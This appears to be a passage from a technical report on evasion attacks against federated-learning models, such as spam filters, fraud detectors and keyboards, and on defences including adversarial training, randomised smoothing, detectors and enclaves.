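*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trained a Japanese language model for Gboard using ordinary federated learning. Over 38 days, 35.5 million devices were available at some point, meaning they were charging, were on Wi-Fi and had enough battery. Of these, 8.5 million contributed to the training, which took 3,000 rounds of 6,500 devices. They made 19.5 million contributions in total, or about 2.3 each, somewhat more than the one that Avent and colleagues thought likely.

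More devices probably received a copy of the model than contributed to it. Another 6.5 million got work from the server at least once but never finished it, for example because someone unplugged the phone. If that work included the model, as it does in FedAvg, about 15 million devices held some version of it. The server was more likely to pick devices that were available often or at unpopular times, so an attacker could improve her chances of being picked by leaving a phone on its charger.

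Google has since put a different system into production. Each device encrypts its training examples and uploads them to Google's servers, where all the training takes place inside trusted execution environments that hide the data from Google's own staff. For a Japanese model, the system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. The devices no longer need a copy of the model for training, so a dishonest client has no early version to keep.

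Google still calls Gboard's new system federated learning, because in 2024 it redefined the term around clients' control over their data. Most other people use the older definition, in which the data stay where they are. *Federated Learning* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's data-protection agency, uses it, for example. Under that definition, Gboard's system is a form of central training with unusually strong privacy protection.

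The finished model still goes to people's phones, where an attacker may be able to extract it. In a live trial of an English model, Daly and colleagues compared groups of 3.5 million devices each. Google publishes the training program so that outsiders can check its privacy guarantees. The program might also help an attacker train a substitute model, but she has little need of one if she can extract the original from her own phone.

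None of these figures measures how many people an attack could affect. That depends on how many phones run the finished model, including those that took no part in training it.

### Apple, hospitals, banks and vehicles

*Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that selects apps and adapts as people's habits change. It is newer than Apple's keyboard and speech models. Ji and colleagues tested it in simulations and by training on real devices. These tests show that the method is feasible, but they don't measure how many people use the trained model.

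Hospitals have used federated learning to study brain tumours because no single site had enough data. The EDPS paper that mentions this work does not say how many hospitals took part or whether any now use the model on patients. Netidee's *Federated Learning and privacy in practice* (2026), a research project's blog post, says federated learning made medical projects such as FeatureCloud and dAIbetes possible, but that scaling the method up for real use remains difficult.

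The clearest figures for banks come from Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between them. Swift (2025) reports that it and 13 financial institutions tested ways of sharing information about fraud. One test used federated learning on ten million artificial transactions, and the resulting model found twice as many known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions. Earlier that year, it had launched an AI-enhanced version of its Payment Controls service for small and medium-sized banks. Swift (2024) says the pilot for that service used past activity on the Swift network, so the live model seems to have been trained centrally.

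The EDPS paper lists object detection, route planning and recognising pedestrians' behaviour as uses in vehicles, but it doesn't name a manufacturer or give the size of a fleet. A 2025 survey, also titled *Federated Learning*, adds collision avoidance in vehicles and predicting equipment failure in factories. These examples show what people want to do with federated learning, but they are poor evidence of what vehicles and factories use today.

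### Can a stranger reach the model?

To cause harm, an attacker must get her altered input to the victim's model, and a person or system must act on the wrong answer. Federated training doesn't change either requirement.

| Use | How a stranger could supply an input | What a wrong output could do |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard corrections | Seldom possible, since the owner does the typing | Insert a wrong word, which the owner can correct |
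| Suggested replies | Send the owner a message | Offer an unsuitable reply, which the owner can ignore |
| Speech recognition | Play a sound near the device or broadcast it | Produce a wrong transcript or command |
| Reading medical scans | Tamper with the scanner, the file or the network | Miss a disease or lead to needless treatment |
| Detecting payment fraud | Make a payment | Let a theft through |
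| Recognising road signs | Put a sticker on a sign | Cause a car to brake or speed up wrongly |
| Predicting machine failure | Tamper with a machine or its sensor | Lead to a breakdown or a needless repair |

Google has used federated learning for next-word prediction and for suggested replies, so strangers can supply input to some of its federated models by sending a message. The harm is small as long as the phone's owner has to choose the suggested reply. A fraud detector is more attractive to an attacker, because she composes the payment and the bank may act on the model's output without human review. But she controls only part of the input. She can choose the amount and the time but can't change the account's history, and the payment still has to send the money to her.

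The number of victims also varies. An altered scan affects one patient, while a sticker on a sign can affect every car that passes. A sound in a television broadcast could affect millions of phones if it still works when played through many different loudspeakers and in different rooms.

### Estimating the number of victims

A simple formula separates the factors that determine how far one attack spreads:

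wrong outputs = N · s · t · (1 − b)

N devices receive the crafted input, and a share s of them run the attacked model or a similar one. The input fools the model on a share t of those devices. Other checks then block a share b of the successful attacks before anyone relies on the result.

In an example with invented numbers, a spammer who has joined a federation to copy its filter sends an advertisement to 1,000,000 phones, 40 per cent of which use the filter. Those phones all have the same version as her copy, and she has checked that the message gets past it, so t is 1. Other checks, such as lists of known spammers, stop a quarter of the messages, so 1,000,000 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.75 = 300,000 arrive.

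Now suppose that each phone has a personalised filter and the message gets past 60 per cent of them. The number of phones reached falls to 180,000. The spammer can partly make up for this by sending a second version of the message, which would gain her nothing against a single shared filter. If each version had an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each filter, at least one would get past 84 per cent of them, and she would reach 252,000 phones. The true figure would probably be lower, because a filter that stops the first version is more likely to stop the second.

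The transfer rates in published experiments can't replace t in this formula, because they are measured over pictures and t is measured over devices. If a million phones share one model, each picture fools either all of them or none.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer when the factors are related. Suppose half of the 400,000 phones are older models, where the message fools every filter and there are no other checks. The other half are newer models, where the message fools no filter and other checks stop half of all spam. The average t is 0.5 and the average b is 0.25, so the formula predicts that 150,000 phones will receive the message. In fact, all 200,000 older phones will. Applying the formula to each group separately and adding the results avoids this error.

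Real deployments divide devices into groups that run different models. Gboard has different models for different languages, and during a trial, phones with the same language run different versions. An attack on the English model may not work on the Japanese one.

### How quickly can the operator replace the model?

The spammer can keep sending messages until the operator fixes the filter and the phones install the update. In Google's trial, the English model took three weeks to train on the new system, while the previous production model had taken two months on the old one. The old system had to wait for suitable devices in every round, but the new one collects the data first, so training can run without the devices.

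Suppose the spammer in the hypothetical case sends one message a day to every phone, and 300,000 get through each day. The operator needs 21 days to train a better filter. After that, a tenth of the phones that still have the old filter install the new one each day, so a phone keeps the old filter for another ten days on average. About 300,000 × 31 = 9.3 million messages get through in total, or 21 million if training takes 60 days. If the filter runs on a server, the operator can replace it for everyone at once, and the total with 21 days of training is 6.3 million.

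A new version helps only if it resists the attack. Li and colleagues found that around 90 per cent or more of the attacks made on earlier versions of a federated model still worked on the final one, so a few more weeks of ordinary training may change little. The operator would have to train the filter on the spammer's messages or add a rule to block them. A rule is usually faster to add, but the spammer can reword her message to get around it.

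### The same model trained centrally

If the operator had trained the spam filter centrally and shipped it to the same phones, the calculation would give the same 300,000, provided the attacker could extract the filter from her own phone. Federated learning might still have lengthened the wait for a replacement filter. A personalised form of federated learning would have reduced the 300,000 figure.

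When the model stays on a server, an insider's advantage over an outsider depends on how easily the outsider can test drafts. Anyone can open an account with an email service, send herself a few hundred messages and see which ones the filter stops. An insider with a copy of the filter saves time and avoids attention, but both may end up with a message that gets through.

Testing a fraud detector is much harder for an outsider. Each test is a real payment from a real account, and the bank may freeze the account after the first few. An employee of a member bank who has a copy of a federated detector can try thousands of simulated payments on it at no risk. Federation therefore adds the most risk where outsiders can't see the model and can't easily test it, as in fraud detection. Swift's federated model for fraud detection was still an experiment in 2025.

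### Attacks on systems in use

NIST (2025) lists several evasion attacks on real systems and describes none of those systems as federated. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that checks identities for American state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, prosecutors said a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

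Researchers also studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector sent pages it could not classify confidently to human analysts. Among 4,600 of these pages, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, about 2 per cent. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used gradients or other optimisation methods.

Criminals who can succeed by blurring a logo don't need to join a federation and copy its model. But the phishing study could find only attacks that left the detector unsure. Analysts would never have seen a well-optimised page that the detector confidently accepted, so the sample is weak evidence of how common such pages are.

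NIST also lists demonstrations by researchers, which it distinguishes from attacks in the wild. Some researchers found a universal bypass for Cylance's malware detector. Others trained a substitute for Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned to evade the real one. Neither group needed a copy of the model from federated training.

The lack of a federated case in NIST's list is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. The list covers only prominent examples, and operators rarely have a reason to disclose how they trained a model that failed. An attack made on a private copy also leaves no queries to find, and the victim may record the result as an ordinary error. If 100 such attacks had taken place and each had a 1 per cent chance of becoming public, the probability of hearing about none of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the probability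 would be about 1 in 38,000. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against large, conspicuous attacks, such as a flood of spam, than against occasional quiet ones. It may also reflect a shortage of targets, since few of the federated systems with published details act on strangers' inputs in ways a criminal could profit from.

### What official guidance covers

Official guidance on federated learning mostly concerns privacy and attacks on training. NIST discusses evasion at length but connects federated learning mainly with poisoning. It does recommend testing against white-box attackers as a worst case, which is sensible for any operator that gives clients a copy of the model.

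The EDPS paper, which describes the technology and doesn't set official policy, doesn't discuss evasion. Its discussion of integrity covers falsified data and manipulated updates, and it suggests checking the updates for statistical outliers. It also warns that attackers could break into models on client devices and reconstruct personal data from them. It notes that phone owners lack the expertise and resources to secure their devices, which also matters for evasion because malware on an honest participant's phone could copy the model for an attacker.

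In Britain, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) warns that privacy technologies of this kind are "not a silver bullet" and that security risks can remain. Researchers have similar priorities. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues selected 217 papers from about 2,000 for their survey, and their example search terms for attacks include "data poisoning" and "backdoor attacks" but not evasion. An operator that relied on this advice would still miss the spammer, because the spammer's updates were honest.

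## Which defences work in a federation, and what do they cost?

The operator of the spam filter can make it harder to fool, try to recognise the spammer's message when it arrives, or stop her from getting a copy of the filter. Making the filter harder to fool, mainly through adversarial training, has the most experimental support. Adversarial training takes several times as much computing as ordinary training, usually lowers accuracy on unaltered messages, and protects less well against an attacker who has a copy of the model.

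### Adversarial training on clients' devices

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a small average loss. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a small average loss even after an attacker has changed every input as harmfully as her budget allows:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on a picture and 4.0 on the worst permitted version of it, while another has losses of 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training would select the first model because it has the lower loss on the clean picture, whereas adversarial training would select the second because its worst-case loss is lower.

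*FAT* describes how clients can do this together. One round works as follows.

1. The server sends the global model to the chosen clients.
2. Each client takes a small batch of its own examples and runs PGD on some of them, using its copy of the model to compute the gradients.
3. The client adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss on the whole batch, altered and unaltered, using the true labels. It then makes new adversarial examples for the next batch, because its model has changed.
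4. Each client uploads its parameters, and the server averages them.

The adversarial examples never leave the client. In the first test, 51 clients held equal shares of the data, took part in every round and altered half of each batch. The table lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD, both in per cent.

| Data set | Budget (maximum norm) | Centralised | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
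| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.15 / 92.76 | 99.09 / 90.92 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | 0.15 | 89.33 / 80.35 | 88.67 / 69.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.20 / 38.58 | 70.29 / 35.59 |

Federated training lowered robust accuracy by two or three points on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and by eleven on Fashion-MNIST. The federated CIFAR-10 model still misclassified about 64 per cent of attacked pictures. The MNIST results are the least informative. In *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a review of how data affect federated learning, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) warn that results on MNIST, which is simple and balanced, can overstate how well a method generalises.

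A model can also score well against PGD without being robust. When malicious clients interfered with training in one of *FAT*'s tests, the MNIST model scored 82 per cent against ordinary PGD but 0.3 per cent against a slightly modified attack.

### How much extra work is it?

An ordinary training step needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each step of PGD needs the same two passes, so an attack with K steps adds K forward and K backward passes to every training step. With ten attack steps, training takes about 11 times as long, so a phone that would have finished in five minutes needs about 55 minutes. If the client alters only half of each batch, training takes about six times as long, and the phone needs about 30 minutes.

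Hong, Wang and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Federated Robustness Propagation* that adversarial training takes 3 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training. Longer training also makes it more likely that people will unplug their phones before the devices finish.

Clients can reduce computation by using weaker attacks or altering fewer examples. Kim and colleagues found that using more than five PGD steps, or altering more than 30 per cent of the data, added little robustness to their defence. With these settings, training would take about 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 times as long as usual. Kim and colleagues also let clients reuse adversarial examples for several rounds, which reduces computation further.

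### Uneven data and too few passes

*FAT*'s second, more realistic test used handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes from 3,500 people, each treated as a client. Three clients trained in each of 2,500 rounds, going through their data once each time, so the model trained on each sample only about twice. Training was unstable and failed to converge when clients altered half or all of their examples from the start.

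Federated adversarial training worked when clients altered 10 per cent of their examples for the first 200 rounds and 80 per cent after that. Robust accuracy reached 33.69 per cent, compared with zero for ordinary FedAvg, but clean accuracy fell from 82.61 to 72.28 per cent. A centrally trained model reached 37.21 per cent robust accuracy and kept 82.11 per cent clean accuracy. The schedule took a lot of tuning, and *FAT* notes that operators may be unable to tune so carefully when they can't see the clients' data.

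Uneven data can remove the benefit of adversarial training. *RobQFL* (2025) tested federated classifiers that use quantum computing. When each client had only a few of the labels, all five levels of adversarial training gave similar results, and training without it did best. The paper's explanation is that clients with different labels compute conflicting updates, which partly cancel out when the server averages them, and that adversarial training makes the conflict worse. The result may not apply to ordinary, non-quantum networks. By contrast, Kim and colleagues found that FedAvg with adversarial training was less robust to attacks between clients when the data were more even.

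One remedy is to correct the loss for skewed labels, which is called calibration. If 90 per cent of a client's images are cats and 10 per cent are dogs, its model learns to predict "cat" when the picture is unclear. A common correction adds the logarithm of each class's share to that class's score during training, which here is −0.1 for cats and −2.3 for dogs. The model must score "dog" 2.2 points above "cat" before the loss treats the two as equally likely, so it has to learn what dogs look like. The client leaves out the correction when it makes predictions. *CalFAT* (2022) applies calibration to federated adversarial training with skewed labels. Calibration takes very little computing, but it cannot make up for a client having no examples of a class.

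Another remedy is to give clients examples of the classes they lack. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025), each client adds a random part of a shared pool to its own data before running PGD. The pool contains the same number of examples from every class, so a client that has only cats and dogs also trains on trucks. But somebody has to provide pictures that the other clients may see, which federated learning is supposed to avoid. Public pictures could fill the pool for common objects, but suitable medical scans are harder to find.

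### Help for weak devices

Some clients may have the resources for adversarial training while others don't. Hong and colleagues try to pass robustness from the first group to the second through batch normalisation, a common network layer. This layer subtracts the mean μ from each activation and divides the result by the standard deviation σ.

Adversarial pictures produce different activations from clean ones, so they need a different μ and σ. Suppose an activation has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean pictures, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 on adversarial ones. If an adversarial picture produces a value of 5, it normalizes to 3 with the clean statistics, far from the usual range, but to 1 with the adversarial ones.

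Strong clients therefore keep two sets of statistics. A weak client makes no adversarial pictures, so it has only the clean set and borrows the other as a weighted average of the strong clients' adversarial statistics. The weights depend on how closely each strong client's clean statistics resemble its own:

weight of client j ∝ exp(similarity to client j / 0.01)

If two strong clients have similarities of 0.99 and 0.97, the first gets 88 per cent of the weight and the second 12 per cent. The weak client then trains its other parameters by passing clean pictures through both sets of statistics. This adds some computation, but the client does not have to generate attacks.

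Hong and colleagues tested the method on 50 users with five kinds of digit images. Robust accuracy was about 56 per cent when only 20 per cent of the users did adversarial training, and at best 62 per cent when all of them did. The users' digits differed in appearance but not in how often each digit occurred, so the result doesn't show that the method can handle skewed labels. The method also worked less well when no strong client had similar data, for example when a user with photographed house numbers had to borrow statistics from users with handwritten digits.

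Clients can also reduce the work by training fewer parameters. *Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) starts from a large pretrained vision model, freezes nearly all of it, and trains small added matrices. The clients share these matrices, but each client keeps its own final layer. For the largest model tested, this reduces the number of trained parameters from 292 million to 1.15 million.

On a computer designed for self-driving cars, *Lorica* reduced memory use for that model from 11.4 to 5.4 gigabytes and the time for one pass through the data from 40 minutes to 23. At that speed, a client that made five passes in each of 50 rounds would still train for about 96 hours. Phones usually have far less computing power.

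*Lorica*'s reported robustness is harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD was 57.52 per cent, compared with 42.50 per cent for FedAvg with standard adversarial training. But the FedAvg model's clean accuracy, measured without an attack, was only 39.25 per cent. An attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so a model's accuracy under the strongest attack cannot exceed its clean accuracy on the same pictures. Either the attack was weak or the FedAvg model's two figures come from different measurements. The savings in memory and time do not depend on these accuracy figures.

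### A defence for brain-computer interfaces

The batch-normalisation statistics that Hong and colleagues share also describe a client's private data. In *SAFE*, Jia, Chen and Wu (2026) keep these statistics on the client because an attacker might use them to reconstruct the data. Their system classifies brain signals recorded from the scalp, for example to tell which movement a person is imagining. Each person is a client, and an institution such as a hospital runs the server.

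*SAFE* has three parts. Each client normalises its signals using the mean and standard deviation of the current mini-batch, which helps because people's signals differ. It also trains on adversarial signals made with FGSM, a one-step attack. Finally, before each update, it shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. This favours models whose loss changes little when their parameters change. Each training step needs about three forward and backward passes instead of one.

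Jia and colleagues tested the model on people who had not taken part in training. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with each class weighted equally, for two of the five data sets. Random guessing would give about 17 per cent on the first and 50 per cent on the second.

| Training | Six movements: clean / white-box / black-box | Two responses: clean / white-box / black-box |
|---|---|---|
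| FedAvg | 35.53 / 10.28 / 26.20 | 77.15 / 67.04 / 69.60 |
| With new normalisation | 42.27 / 12.94 / 40.85 | 81.23 / 70.95 / 79.47 |
| With adversarial training | 26.11 / 20.27 / 25.51 | 79.19 / 72.62 / 73.88 |
| With both | 40.71 / 25.04 / 40.09 | 80.44 / 73.78 / 79.62 |
| Full *SAFE* | 41.86 / 27.75 / 41.32 | 81.62 / 75.11 / 80.44 |

Normalisation accounts for nearly all the improvement against black-box attacks. Adversarial training matters more against white-box attacks. On the six movements, it lowered clean accuracy by nine points when used alone, but by less than two when combined with the new normalisation. *SAFE* also had higher average clean accuracy than every centrally trained model in the comparison, on all five data sets. Protecting a model therefore need not reduce its accuracy if another part of the method corrects for differences between clients.

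The white-box tests included AutoAttack, which is much stronger than the FGSM used in training, but the perturbations were small, at 1 to 5 per cent of the signal's standard deviation. The tests classified signals in batches of eight, so the result for each signal depended partly on the other seven. An attacker who could alter several signals might use some to distort the normalisation of the rest. Jia and colleagues do not report an attack designed to do this. The data sets were small, with 8 to 14 people each.

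### Reweighting the parts of a picture

Xiong and colleagues combine adversarial training with a filter on the input. The filter uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a picture as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern has a singular value that measures its strength:

x = U Σ Vᵀ, filtered picture = U (Σ ⊙ M) Vᵀ

U and V contain the patterns, Σ contains the singular values, and ⊙ multiplies the singular values entry by entry by a mask M, which the client learns during training. Suppose a two-by-two picture has the pixels 0.9 and 0.7 in the top row and 0.7 and 0.9 in the bottom row. It is the sum of an even grey of 0.8 and a chequerboard of plus or minus 0.1. If the mask keeps the first pattern and halves the second, the top row becomes 0.85 and 0.75, and the bottom row becomes 0.75 and 0.85. The mask is meant to weaken patterns that attacks exploit while keeping those that identify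 the object.

The table compares this with ordinary federated adversarial training for a WideResNet, a large image network. The attack was VMIFGSM with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Every undefended model scored below 1 per cent under attack.

| Data | Clean: adversarial training → with filter | Attacked: adversarial training → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 85.97 → 86.40 | 80.57 → 83.93 |
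| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 74.50 → 77.49 | 47.47 → 56.73 |
| SVHN, IID | 95.69 → 95.50 | 54.90 → 56.48 |
| SVHN, non-IID | 90.75 → 92.00 | 23.47 → 25.20 |

The filter helped most on non-IID CIFAR-10, where it added more than nine points of robust accuracy. On non-IID SVHN it added less than two points, and the model still misclassified three quarters of the attacked images. Non-IID data lowered robust accuracy far more than the filter raised it. With adversarial training alone, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 33 points lower on non-IID data than on IID data.

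These figures probably overstate the protection, because Xiong and colleagues do not report any attack designed to defeat the filter. The attacker made her examples on her own local model using four standard methods. The accuracy of 83.93 per cent at 8/255 is not directly comparable with results on RobustBench, where the best model scores about ten points lower under white-box attacks on the model itself. A client who has the filter could run PGD through the decomposition as well as the network, much as an attacker can run it through a blur. She could also look for one change that works with many different masks.

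### Giving clients different models

Qi and colleagues give each client a somewhat different model to suit its data. Kim and colleagues use such differences to make it harder for one client to attack another. Their defence, pFedDef, adds adversarial training to FedEM, in which each client uses its own mixture of three shared models. The table compares pFedDef with FedAvg plus adversarial training. A score of 1 means the model was always right.

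| Data set | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy against insiders | Robust accuracy against outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | pFedDef | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| CelebA | FedAvg, adversarial | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| CelebA | pFedDef | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Fake News | FedAvg, adversarial | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Fake News | pFedDef | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

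Kim and colleagues claim a relative gain of at least 60 per cent in robustness against insiders. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose from 0.30 to 0.48. Adversarial training seems to make the clients' models differ more from one another. The average distance between two clients' decision boundaries, measured in the direction of an attack, was 4.5 under FedEM and 32.7 under pFedDef.

On CIFAR-10, pFedDef's gain came with a loss of 14 points of clean accuracy and 15 points of robustness against outsiders. If every input were an attack, pFedDef would give more correct answers only when insiders made more than about 45 per cent of the attacks. In practice, most inputs are clean. If 1 per cent are attacks, all by insiders, an error on an attacked input would have to do about 77 times as much harm as an error on a clean input for pFedDef to be worthwhile. That may be true for a fraud detector but probably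 isn't for a photo album. On CelebA and Fake News, pFedDef had no such loss of clean accuracy.

FedAvg's good results against outsiders may not hold if the outsiders build their attacks on a better-suited model. Here they used a separate FedAvg model that apparently had no adversarial training, and Zhang and colleagues found that attacks transfer better from a model that has had a little adversarial training.

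pFedDef remained robust when Kim and colleagues attacked it with the average of the changes computed by up to three malicious clients. It would probably face a harder test if one malicious client searched for a single change that fools many mixtures.

Training three models instead of one roughly triples the computing and the amount of data each client uploads, and PGD adds more computing on top of that. Kim and colleagues let strong clients make some of the weak clients' share of adversarial examples. Suppose two clients have equally large data sets and the same mixture, and the target is to alter 30 per cent of all examples. If one client can't make any adversarial examples, the other alters 60 per cent of its own.

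A simpler method may work nearly as well. When clients adversarially trained a FedAvg model and then continued training it on their own data, robustness against insiders rose to a similar level. Too much of this extra training made the models overfit, which reduced clean accuracy.

### Guarantees from random noise

All of these results depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Randomised smoothing instead gives a mathematical guarantee. The device makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and returns the label the classifier gives most often. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability p, above one half, no change smaller than this radius can alter the answer:

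R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The radius is measured in the Euclidean norm. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. If p falls to 0.7, the radius shrinks to 0.26.

This guarantee suits a federation because it holds even against an insider who knows every parameter. It also doesn't depend on how the clients trained the model, so they can train it by adding noise to their own pictures instead of running PGD. Kim and colleagues cite a method by Chen, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) that combines smoothing with federated adversarial training.

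The radii are small compared with the budgets in most attack experiments. A change of 8/255 to every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 picture has a Euclidean norm of 1.74, so a radius of 0.64 covers a budget of only about 3/255 in the maximum norm. Covering 8/255 with σ at 0.5 requires p to be at least 0.99975. The device would have to classify about 27,000 noisy copies and get the same label every time to establish that with 99.9 per cent confidence. At five milliseconds per copy, this would take more than two minutes for one picture.

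Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly with a guarantee that covers the chosen budget. It tends to be low even with central training. The certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 33 per cent at 8/255. Non-IID data would probably reduce it further by making the model less confident, so that it gives the same label to fewer noisy copies of an input.

### Detectors on clients' devices

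An operator can add a detector without retraining the model, but detectors fail against attackers who can optimise against them. If every client's device has the detector, the attacker has a copy too. She can compute its gradients, or revise and retest her message until the detector no longer flags it. Giving each client a different detector would make this harder, though Carlini and Wagner's attacks usually worked even without the detector's parameters.

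Federated learning also makes it hard to gather the inputs a detector needs. When the model runs on people's phones, the server never receives the queries a stateful detector would compare. Sending them to the server would expose private messages and photographs, and would not reveal the drafts the spammer tests on her own phone. A batch test has a similar problem, because each phone may receive only one copy of her message among hundreds of ordinary ones.

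Differences between clients' data make it difficult to set a single alarm threshold. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean inputs for 900 clients and 32 per cent for another 100 with unusual data. The average is 5 per cent, so the operator might think the detector works well, even though those 100 clients lose nearly a third of their legitimate inputs. Each client could set its own threshold, but a client with few examples can't estimate a low false-alarm rate accurately.

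An operator could still look for attacks by counting alarms, without collecting the inputs, and secure aggregation could hide which phones raised them. Suppose 400,000 phones have slightly different detectors, and one phone in 100 raises an alarm on an ordinary day. That is about 4,000 alarms a day, and if they are independent, the total usually varies by less than 130. A message that only one phone in 100 detects would double the total, but so could a harmless event, such as a new style of newsletter. The method would fail if the detectors were identical, because a message that got past the spammer's own copy would get past all the others.

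### Keeping the model from the clients

An operator can instead try to stop clients from reading the model. Encrypting the model file is the simplest way and doesn't expose the clients' data, but an attacker who controls the phone can copy the model once the app decrypts it. Encryption also prevents honest clients from inspecting the model for backdoors or checking what it does with their data.

Homomorphic encryption lets the phone run the model without decrypting its parameters. This is far slower than ordinary computation, and the results are also encrypted. In the simplest design, the phone sends each result to the server for decryption, which exposes every prediction to the server.

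An enclave, or trusted execution environment, on the phone keeps both the model and the input on the device. The phone's owner must trust the chip's manufacturer and can't see what the program inside the enclave does. An attacker can still train a substitute model on the original model's outputs.

Google's newer keyboard system has its enclaves on the server, so an insider no longer gets an early copy of the model. But the training examples leave the phone, and their privacy depends on the enclaves and their software. The finished model still goes to people's phones.

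The operator can also withhold the finished model by making all predictions on the server, which lets him look for suspicious series of queries and replace a faulty model immediately. But users then have to send the server every input, which may reveal more than the training did. A spam filter would need to receive every email, including those from people who never agreed to help train it. Users whose email provider already has those messages would lose little privacy compared with people whose messages had previously stayed on their phones.

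Server-side prediction also comes too late if clients have already received the model through FedAvg. The ten hospitals in the earlier example would still have their copies, even if other clinics could only send scans to the server. The operator could train the model further before using it, but Li and colleagues found that most attacks made using old copies still fooled the final model.
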